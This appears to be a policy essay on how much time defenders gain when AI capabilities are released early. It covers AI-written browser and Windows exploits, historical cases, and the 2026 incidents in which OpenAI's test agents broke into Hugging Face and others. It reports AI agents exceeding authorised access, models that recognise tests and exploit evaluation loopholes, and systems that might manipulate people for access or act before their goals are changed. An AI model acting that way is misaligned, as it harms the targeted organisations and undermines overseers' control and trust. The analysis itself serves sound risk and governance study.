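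Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test, ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Z.ai published the weights in late August, about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, but Z.ai's own warning about GLM-5.3 makes the result more credible.

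A broader measure suggests a longer delay. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 scored about as well in October as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Defenders may therefore have had a head start of more than 20 weeks on most cyber tasks but only about 20 on writing browser exploits, the skill that most worried Anthropic.

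Defenders who had to wait for access also had a much shorter head start. A business that first received code scans by Mythos 5 on 21 August had them for about a week before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### From patch to exploit in hours

Experts used to need weeks to work backwards from a patch to an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious 2023 flaw, took about two weeks.

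Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave several Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two. The median patch was public in Firefox's source code for 19 days before users could get the release containing it, so an attacker could have had a working exploit well before users could update.

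They also tested 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Even Windows Autopatch, a relatively fast update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and does not force a restart until day 11.

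These tests covered only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran in the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows exploits required an account on the machine. Attackers would also have to find targets and avoid detection.

Epoch AI's October experiment came closer to a complete attack, using GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model read Firefox's public source code, picked out fixes that had not yet reached users and combined flaws into an exploit that could steal a file from anyone who visited a web page. It succeeded against six releases in a row, for roughly $1,000 each. The Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours. Each also used an unpublished flaw that the model had found itself. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after a warning from Epoch AI.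 The same approach failed against Chrome, even after the researchers spent about $100,000.

These speeds suggest that Landolt and colleagues underestimate the danger of exploits derived from patches. They assume that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 0.29 chance each week of deriving an exploit from a patch, which implies an average of three and a half weeks. They found that this rate hardly affected their results, but they were comparing it with other steps that also took weeks. If exploits follow a patch within hours, vendors have to ship the patch and users have to install it before attackers get the model.

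### Comparing need with supply

Under that stricter standard, one flaw requires about 10 weeks of work and nine weeks of installation. The table compares these times and the windows from the game with the measured delays, converted from months where necessary.

| Estimate | Weeks |
|---|---:|
| **Head start needed** | |
| Best window for one flaw | 12 |
| One flaw, with the patch fully installed | 19 |
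| Best window for two flaws | 24 |
| **Head start available** | |
| General open-weight lag (Epoch AI, May) | 17 |
| Cyber lag (AISI, July) | 17–30 |
| Cyber lag (Epoch AI, October) | 26–30 |
| Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3, by exploit-writing | 20 |

The ranges overlap, so a head start of four to seven months can be enough for a maker that gets access on the first day, has few flaws to fix and can update its users quickly, but it leaves little room for delay. The game also never includes more than three flaws, while open-source maintainers have thousands of reports waiting.

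Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the head start by delaying the release of their weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 delayed the weights by two weeks. Those two weeks were about a tenth of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. The laboratory with the best model can't secure such a delay alone, because the delay depends on what its competitors do.

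Makers and users have more control over how long repairs take. Faster installation would save the most time in this calculation. Cutting installation from nine weeks to the 11 days that Windows Autopatch takes would save more than seven weeks, whereas doubling the defenders' chances of finding a flaw, building a patch and testing it would save less than five. Landolt and colleagues found that, of the skills AI provides, building and testing patches had the greatest effect on damage, so a model that only finds more flaws helps less.

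Software makers can also give attackers less time to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes visible. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Epoch AI recommends delivering fixes sooner after they are published, and not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. But faster releases leave less time for testing, and a faulty update can stop a hospital's computers just as an attack can.

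Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of flaws instead, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. This would reduce the need for a head start, but rewriting old software can take years.

Systems with the patch lag that Hendrycks and colleagues describe need a far longer head start than any in the table. A factory that stops its machines for maintenance once a year may have to wait up to a year to install an available patch.

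## What separates the cases where defences arrived in time from those where they did not

Time alone does not explain which defences came soon enough. The British army equipped every soldier against chlorine in eleven weeks, while American victims of deepfakes waited more than seven years for a federal law. For each of the seven cases, the table lists the first defence that reached many of the people at risk, with the two hacking tools in separate rows. Nobody has measured how well some of these defences work.

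| Case | What became available | First broad defence | Delay | Who had to act | Who bore the harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Chlorine, April 1915 | Hood for every British soldier | 11 weeks | One army | Soldiers | Helped against phosgene, not enough against mustard gas |
| Colour copiers | Copiers, then cheap printers | Redesigned banknotes | 6 years from the 1985 forecast | Central banks, a few dozen equipment makers | Shops | Counterfeits stayed rare |
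| Firesheep | Tool for hijacking accounts, October 2010 | Default encryption at Facebook | 2 years 9 months | A few large websites | Users of open Wi-Fi | Lasting repair after long exposure |
| EternalBlue | Leaked exploit, April 2017 | Microsoft's patch | Ready 31 days before the leak | Every organisation using Windows | Patients, companies | Many had not installed it |
| Synthetic DNA | Virus made from ordered DNA, 2002 | Suppliers' shared screening rules | 7 years | More than 700 suppliers | No known victims | Large gaps, no known attack |
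| Deepfakes | Face-swapped videos, late 2017 | American federal law | 7 years 5 months | Legislators, platforms | Mostly women and girls | Late for most victims |
| Machine-written persuasion | GPT-2, February 2019 | Accurate detectors for long texts | About 6 years | Schools, platforms, readers | Readers, honest students | No lasting defence against persuasion |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access for defenders, April 2026 | 271 fixes in Firefox | Same month | Software makers, volunteers, users | Users of unrepaired software | Fast at prepared companies, slow elsewhere |

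### Six conditions for a timely defence

These cases suggest that a defence is more likely to arrive in time if:

1. a repair exists in principle
2. few people have to act, or a chokepoint covers everyone
3. those who can act also bear the harm
4. people can see the harm and trace its cause
5. users can install the repair as fast as its makers produce it
6. the next version attacks by the same route

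Each condition has exceptions.

Masks could keep chlorine out of the lungs, and websites could stop Firesheep with encryption that had existed since 1994, but nobody has a comparable fix for persuasive chatbots. Biology may have similar gaps. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A partial defence can still be enough if each failure does limited damage. New banknote features could only delay professional counterfeiters, but counterfeits stayed rare and each fake note did limited damage. An engineered pandemic would do far more damage, so a partial defence against one may not be enough.

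Facebook could protect all its users by changing its own servers, whereas thousands of organisations had to install the patch against EternalBlue. The number of actors who must respond matters especially when an attacker can try one after another. If each DNA supplier has a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous order, and their mistakes are independent, a customer who tries ten suppliers has a 65% chance of finding one that fills it. Still, having few actors helps only if they can and will act. The Russian army had a single command but lacked the factories and transport to supply masks quickly. xAI had complete control over Grok but released its image tool without adequate safeguards.

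Those who can act against a threat need a reason to do so. The British army had a strong reason to hurry its defences against gas, because it was losing its own soldiers. Most legislators had no such personal reason to act on sexual deepfakes. Shops bore the losses from counterfeiting, but central banks paid to redesign banknotes because they wanted to keep people's confidence in money. Having a reason is not always enough. The NHS trusts that failed to patch their computers suffered the disruption themselves, but they had underestimated the risk. A government can create such a reason, as Britain did by making banks refund most victims of payment fraud.

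The effects of chlorine were obvious, but people who talked to a persuasive chatbot could hardly tell which of its claims were false. Bernardi and colleagues expect harm from AI to be commonly hard to recognise because AI often contributes to it in indirect, diffuse and unpredictable ways, much more so than smoking does. But the visibility of harm does not fully explain when defences arrive. American officials began work on banknotes before copiers had done much damage, and the very visible harm of deepfakes did not bring a quick federal law. Bernardi and colleagues write that a society may fail to use a remedy it knows about because too few people understand it, institutions lack the money or expertise to carry it out, or countries fail to coordinate.

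Mozilla sends its repairs directly to users, while many English hospitals left Microsoft's patch uninstalled. Schneier concluded from the Firefox results that AI favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) describes a memo in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, expected attackers to benefit more because organisations had not built their patching routines for so many flaws. A government could look for this problem before a release by checking patch adoption rates, which the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes as one measure of a country's ability to cope with cyberattacks. Banknotes are again the exception, because installation only has to be fast relative to the threat. Old designs circulated for years, but this did limited damage because counterfeiting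 also grew slowly.

Masks helped against phosgene because it entered through the lungs, as chlorine did, but they could not protect the skin from mustard gas. A new attack can also evade a defence when it takes the same route as an old one. Orders of DNA for AI-designed toxins would go through the same suppliers as orders for natural ones, but nearly all the ricin variants in Microsoft's early test got past the screening software.

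### Why software can mislead as a model for AI

Shevlane and Dafoe arrive at similar conditions by asking whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on how many would have learned it anyway and how many can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew it, how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard the solution is to spread.

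An invented example shows how these factors interact. Suppose 20 attackers already know of a weakness and publication would tell 50 more who can use it. Each attacker does one unit of damage a week until a repair is in place, which takes w weeks from the day defenders learn of the weakness. Without publication, they would learn of it 40 weeks later. The total damage is

with publication: 70w

without publication: 20(40 + w).

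Publication reduces the damage if defenders can finish the repair in less than 16 weeks. It cuts the damage from 880 units to 280 for a software patch that takes four weeks, but raises it from 3,920 units to 10,920 for locks that take three years to replace. If only two attackers knew of the weakness beforehand, publication would help only if defenders could finish the repair in about a week and a half.

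Software often meets both requirements. Patches are usually quick, and attackers may well find a flaw themselves, since that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed this reasoning when they argued over GPT-2. OpenAI described its staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from computer security. A University of Washington team published Grover, a model built to generate fake news, arguing that attackers could make their own, defenders needed to study the threat, and secrecy would not work. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who replicated GPT-2, criticised OpenAI for delaying several months when software researchers often wait only about one.

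Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison fails if the weakness is a useful social habit, such as trusting a familiar voice. They also doubt that detection solves the problem. When Grover's developers discarded the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. Detecting cloned voices might require a company to monitor telephone calls, and the detector would sometimes flag genuine calls. The most important defenders may also learn little from publication, because large platforms employ AI researchers who could discover the same thing themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so this is not a complete argument for secrecy.

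Deepfakes and persuasion fit their prediction fairly well. Mythos Preview is harder to place because it is an AI model whose misuse targets software. By their reasoning, it should be easier to defend against than voice cloning, and Mozilla's experience supports that. But the backlog in open-source software suggests patches are no longer as easy to produce as they assumed.

### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

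Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defender finds D. Each side finds flaws at random, and a flaw that the defender finds is no longer useful to the attacker. On average, the attacker then has

S = A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws, as long as neither side has found more than N. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the numbers are:

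| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Once each side has found half the flaws, further searching helps the defender, until the attacker finds none that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in land invasions. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, probably in part because of its cost, and Germany exploited the gap. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defence might have done notably better.

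Mozilla was hoping to reach the favourable end of this curve when it wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". In the model, though, the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported flaws by November. At that rate, a defender who finds 80 of 100 flaws repairs ten. An attacker who also finds 80 can then use 80 × 90/100 = 72 flaws instead of 16, so better search tools would have helped the attacker far more than the defender.

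Programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders win in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender, but it can help only if the defender repairs the shared flaws first.

Some contests may never reach the stage that favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is a ship under missile attack. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. That means 2.5 missiles get through in an attack of ten and 25 in an attack of 100, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. The ship cannot surround itself with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens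 and attacks that trick people, such as phishing, for later research. Persuasion looks more like the missile case than the software case, since nobody can prepare people for every possible argument.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses a different model, in which the defender's early advantage can shrink as the defender invests more. Part of what an attacker gains from AI comes from eroding the defender's AI, so a larger defence gives the attacker more to erode. This model compares what each extra unit of investment achieves for the two sides, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe count remaining flaws, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if defenders invest. Leading technology companies probably will, but if a hospital does nothing, an attacker can use every flaw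 they find there.

### Missing disasters and successful secrets

The seven cases are not a random sample. They are well documented, and in most of them people built at least some defence. They also differ in how the capability appeared. The German army used chlorine as a weapon, manufacturers sold copiers for profit, and EternalBlue was stolen. Only OpenAI, with GPT-2, and Anthropic, with Mythos Preview, limited a release partly to give others time to prepare.

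The cases compared here leave out successful secrecy, and some of those omitted cases might have gone badly if people had published early. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made countries such as India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities. Disasters from which a society never recovered are missing too, because that society could not write up what it had learned. Even a random sample could easily miss such disasters. If every early release had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a series of seven releases would avoid one about 70% of the time.

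Seven cases are also too few to show which conditions matter most, since six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. And anyone who knows how a case ended can easily describe it so that the conditions seem to fit. The conditions are more useful as a checklist of what to investigate before a release than as a way to predict the result.

### Whether the release caused the defence

Nobody can observe what would have happened without each release, so the best substitute is often a comparison within a case. For example, earlier tools had exposed the same weakness as Firesheep but changed very little. The table rates the evidence that each capability's appearance led people to build the defence.

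| Case | Strength of the claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Strong | Soldiers had pads within two days, while earlier warnings had produced none |
| Colour copiers | Moderate | Officials could study early machines, but acted on a forecast |
| Firesheep | Moderate for optional encryption, weak for default encryption | Facebook also had to respond to password theft in Tunisia |
| EternalBlue | None for the patch, strong for the NHS's emergency checks | Microsoft released the patch before the leak, and the NHS began its checks on the day of WannaCry |
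| Synthetic DNA | Moderate | The work on the 1918 virus led to official advice, but horsepox had little visible effect |
| Deepfakes | Strong for the new laws, weak for the quiet elections of 2024 | People who wanted to mislead voters already had cheaper methods |
| Machine-written persuasion | Strong for research on detection, weak for schools | Researchers used GPT-2's output, while schools reacted to ChatGPT |
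| Claude Mythos Preview | Strong for Firefox, weak for open-source software | Open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle |

Even a strong rating does not show that an earlier release was better than a later one. People would probably have built masks after any major gas attack. The argument for early release also requires that the weak version left people better protected against the strong one than they would otherwise have been. Gas offers some support for this, because if the Germans had begun with phosgene, British soldiers would have met it without even the partial protection of a hood. However, success with chlorine may also have encouraged both sides to develop other gases. Deepfakes offer much less support, because American legislators made little use of the early warning while the number of victims grew.

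### Who pays for the learning

An early release can harm some people before the lessons learned from it protect others. The French and Algerian soldiers at Ypres had no masks, but the British soldiers who faced phosgene eight months later did. A law passed in 2025 could do little for a woman if fake images of her had circulated since 2018. None of these people had agreed to take part in an experiment, unlike the volunteers who tested whether AI helped them in a biology laboratory.

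Defenders of early release can reply that people would have been harmed later anyway, perhaps more severely. Suppose a late release would harm five people in every 1,000, while an early one would harm one in 1,000 at first and, thanks to better defences, only one more in 1,000 later. If everyone faces the same risk, early release cuts each person's chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.2%, so everyone has a reason to prefer it before knowing who the victims will be.

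That reasoning fails if one group bears most of the early harm and another gets most of the protection. Deepfake pornography overwhelmingly targets women, so the risk was never shared equally. The reasoning also depends on how soon a rival would release something similar and how much defenders would learn from it, which a developer rarely knows. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a rule for the whole field applies here, because if every developer releases a model on the grounds that the harm is coming anyway, together they make it come sooner.

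The reply is more convincing if attackers already have the capability and quieter warnings have failed. Butler could say both about Firesheep. It is much less convincing if a private warning would be enough, as it was when Microsoft's researchers got DNA screening software upgraded in ten months without any known victims.

Compensation can answer part of the objection. Bernardi and colleagues suggest compensation schemes to spread the cost of cyberattacks, much as British banks' refunds spread the cost of payment fraud. But money does little for people whose sexual images keep reappearing, and it cannot help someone who has died.

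Giving a capability to defenders first should reduce the number of people harmed, but someone has to choose whom to protect. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that it was still a "huge, open question" how much Glasswing would benefit organisations with fewer resources. Ji also asked whether AI companies should be the ones to invite the partners and set the terms.

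## Whether defences built against weaker systems hold against stronger ones

An early release can protect people later only if there is carry-over, meaning that defences built against the weak version still help against a stronger one. Let e be the share of harm that a defence prevents against the weak version, and c the fraction of that protection that carries over. If the stronger version would do harm H without the defence, and releasing the weak version early adds harm h, the release is worthwhile when

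ceH > h.

With e = 0.8, H = 100 and h = 10, an early release is justified only if c is above 0.125. So if the stronger version is much more dangerous, even a little carry-over can justify it. But c can be zero, or negative if people trust a defence that no longer works. The formula also leaves out the chance that the release makes the stronger version arrive sooner.

Defending against weaker AI systems can help with stronger ones in three ways. A specific defence, such as a filter or a patch, may still work. General capacity, such as agencies, trained staff and reporting channels, may help people build the next defence. The experience may also leave politicians more willing to act.

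### Specific defences and general capacity

Defences against a specific threat often fail when the threat changes. Gas masks could not protect skin from mustard gas, deepfake detectors fail on images from new generators, and DNA screening software missed redesigned toxins. Defences last longer if they don't have to recognise the attack, such as encryption of web traffic or a bank's rule of calling back on a known number. A software patch permanently removes one flaw, but a stronger model may find others.

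General capacity has a better record. DNA suppliers had worked together on shared standards for years, which probably helped them upgrade their screening software within ten months. After an outbreak of the respiratory illness MERS infected 186 people in South Korea in 2015, the government made it easier to approve tests in an emergency and trace patients' contacts. These changes helped the country test widely for COVID-19 in early 2020, weeks before most others.

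Capacity can even help against a danger that nobody has identified. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used that rule to hold back thalidomide because the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. She did not yet know that the drug caused severe birth defects.

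But defensive capacity has to be maintained. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), staff and budget cuts have weakened CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, during a surge of AI-enabled attacks. The government's centre for testing AI models has changed its name twice and recently had turnover in its leadership and staff. By contrast, Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) describes how Virginia is building capacity through a governor's directive that requires a statewide plan for AI-related cyberattacks, briefings at least every quarter and a practice exercise every year.

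### AI progress and the speed of institutions

A defence that would work against a stronger system doesn't help if the system arrives before the defence is in place. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of these tasks tripled over that year, it doubled about every seven and a half months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that a similar measure was doubling every 4.2 months. Laws and physical changes usually take much longer than either doubling time to put in place.

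| Change | Time |
|---|---:|
| Length of programming tasks doubles, at the slower rate | 7.5 months |
| Length of programming tasks doubles, at the faster rate | 4.2 months |
| Open-weight model nearly matches Mythos Preview at browser exploits | 5 months |
| EU ban on nudification tools takes effect after the Grok scandal | 11 months |
| American DNA screening policy, from order to full effect | 29 months |
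| New security feature on American banknotes | 2–5 years |
| American federal law on sexual deepfakes | 7 years 5 months |

In the 29 months that the DNA screening policy needs, the length of tasks would grow about 14-fold at the slower rate and 120-fold at the faster one. Neither rate is certain to continue, and task length does not measure danger directly. Still, officials who write a rule for current systems should expect systems to be much more capable by the time it takes effect.

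Legislators can allow for this by giving an agency the power to update requirements, as the DNA policy does by having NIST test screening software. They can also make the problem worse by blocking new rules. A proposed federal law would have stopped states from making certain AI rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

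Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act before they understand a risk, they may get stuck with measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed.

### Systems that act on their own

Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument because societies' experience with criminals may not apply to an AI system that causes harm on its own initiative.

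Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide loss of control over AI into three degrees:

- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction

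Nobody can practise on a strict loss of control, so preparing for one depends partly on whether lessons from deviations carry over. That depends in part on what people learn. A company that trains a model to stop one kind of misbehaviour may learn little about the next model. Stix and colleagues recommend limits that rely less on understanding a system's abilities and motives. A developer or user can keep AI out of certain high-stakes settings, restrict the tools and resources it can reach, and give it only the permissions a task requires. They argue that these limits would be useful even if researchers learned to give AI the right goals, because systems could still malfunction.

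These limits could also work fairly well against stronger systems because they don't rely on recognising a particular kind of misbehaviour. But Stix and colleagues warn that a very advanced system could manipulate people into granting it more access. Economic pressure could also lead people to grant more access, since a system with more access can do more useful work.

A safeguard that passes every test on a weak model may also fail on a stronger model that behaves differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

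### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Other incidents followed, some at other companies and some involving government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

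The known incidents look like deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale. They were also public, recent and easy to connect to AI, so they are a good test of whether limited harm creates the will to prevent greater harm. The model that started the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, which supports the concern in the AI Futures post about what companies do with models internally.

The companies responded first. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) reported a second pause at OpenAI in September, after which the company said it expected to have to pause again. The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. Reuters reported on 28 September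 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it calls for each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. The accord has no penalties, and no government agency supervises it.

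CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies that signed the accord had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board reviews by then. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI, and its head promised a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February.

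### Congress, the states and China

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside customers. The Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

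Other federal bills also stalled. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the caucus plans to respond rapidly to AI incidents by assessing their causes and informing Congress's response. This could become useful, but the caucus has no power to make companies cooperate.

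The main state safety laws had already passed. California's 2025 law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the largest developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could still override state rules. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred new state requirements on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. In November, its Democratic co-author proposed that stricter state laws remain in force.

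In Utah, a bill by Fiefia would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in February (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). He plans to reintroduce it in 2027. If it passes, the summer's incidents may have helped, but so may the seat Fiefia has won in the senate.

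The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure and the break-in looked like a deliberate attack. Before the two presidents met again in November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking what would count as an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

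### Which measures bind

| Measure | Legally binding? | What could end or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | No | OpenAI ended them |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | A new decision by OpenAI |
| White House accord | No | Companies or the White House losing interest |
| US–China incident channel | No known penalties | Worse relations between the two countries |
| Virginia's directive | On state agencies | A later governor |
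| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Yes | A decision by the FTC |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | A federal law that overrides it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed | The end of this Congress in January |

The binding measures in this table rely mostly on laws that predate the break-ins. The FTC, for example, is using its existing consumer protection powers. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas (legal demands for documents) about recent security incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most of the new measures last only as long as a company or president wants them to.

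Voluntary promises can still matter. If a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, the FTC might accuse it of deceiving the public, though nobody has tested this. The pauses also gave OpenAI time to fix weaknesses in its own systems, and those repairs remain after training resumes. But a pause of 11 days is too short for a legislature or a hospital to prepare.

### Whether warning shots lead to good policy

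AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for a limited disaster or near miss that reveals a greater danger. Many early writers on AI risk expected no such warning, because they thought a dangerous system would seem safe until it was too late to stop it. Others now consider warnings more likely. AI abilities are uneven, so a system might attempt something harmful and fail because it lacks one necessary skill. Developers also replace models often, and a model that expected them to change its goals might act before it was ready.

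A visible failure may make safety rules easier to pass, because politicians no longer have to act on a forecast. Chlorine gas attacks prompted the adoption of gas masks, and deaths from a poisonous medicine in 1937 prompted new drug regulation. Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933, so reformers had a proposal ready when the deaths drew public attention, and Congress passed a law within a year.

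In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland found that earthquakes led to more debate in Congress about reducing future damage than hurricanes did, partly because a community of scientists and engineers was already promoting specific measures. After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Some AI safety researchers therefore want to prepare policies and agree on how to investigate incidents before the next one happens.

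People can also misread a warning. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control. Definitions differ on whether it requires an AI system more intelligent than humans and whether people can regain control afterwards. One official may therefore dismiss an early sign that another considers serious. If experts describe every minor failure as a loss of control, the public may stop believing them.

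Blaming the wrong cause is another danger. When TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and Congress responded that October with new aviation security measures. Investigators later concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank. One of the measures required the government to certify the companies that screened passengers. This was relevant to a real danger, but it had still not taken effect when hijackers attacked in September 2001.

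Attention to disasters also fades. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that after a flood in an American community, the number of households there with flood insurance rose by about 9%, then fell back to its old level within about a decade. Politicians may have little reason to counter this. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though each dollar spent on preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage.

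The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Voters still cared about AI in the November elections. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But WilmerHale attributes the interest in AI to lost jobs, higher electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A new Congress could respond to all of those concerns without making an AI agent any less likely to break into another company.

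The break-ins were not always the main reason politicians acted on safety, either. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher was the main reason for a bipartisan Senate bill. In November, a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent drew attention in Congress to chip exports. Chip controls may slow the spread of some capabilities, but they do not make a company's tests safer.

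Waiting for a larger warning could do great harm. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that he expects deadly mistakes by military AI to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would prefer that officials work out in advance how such errors could start or prolong a war.
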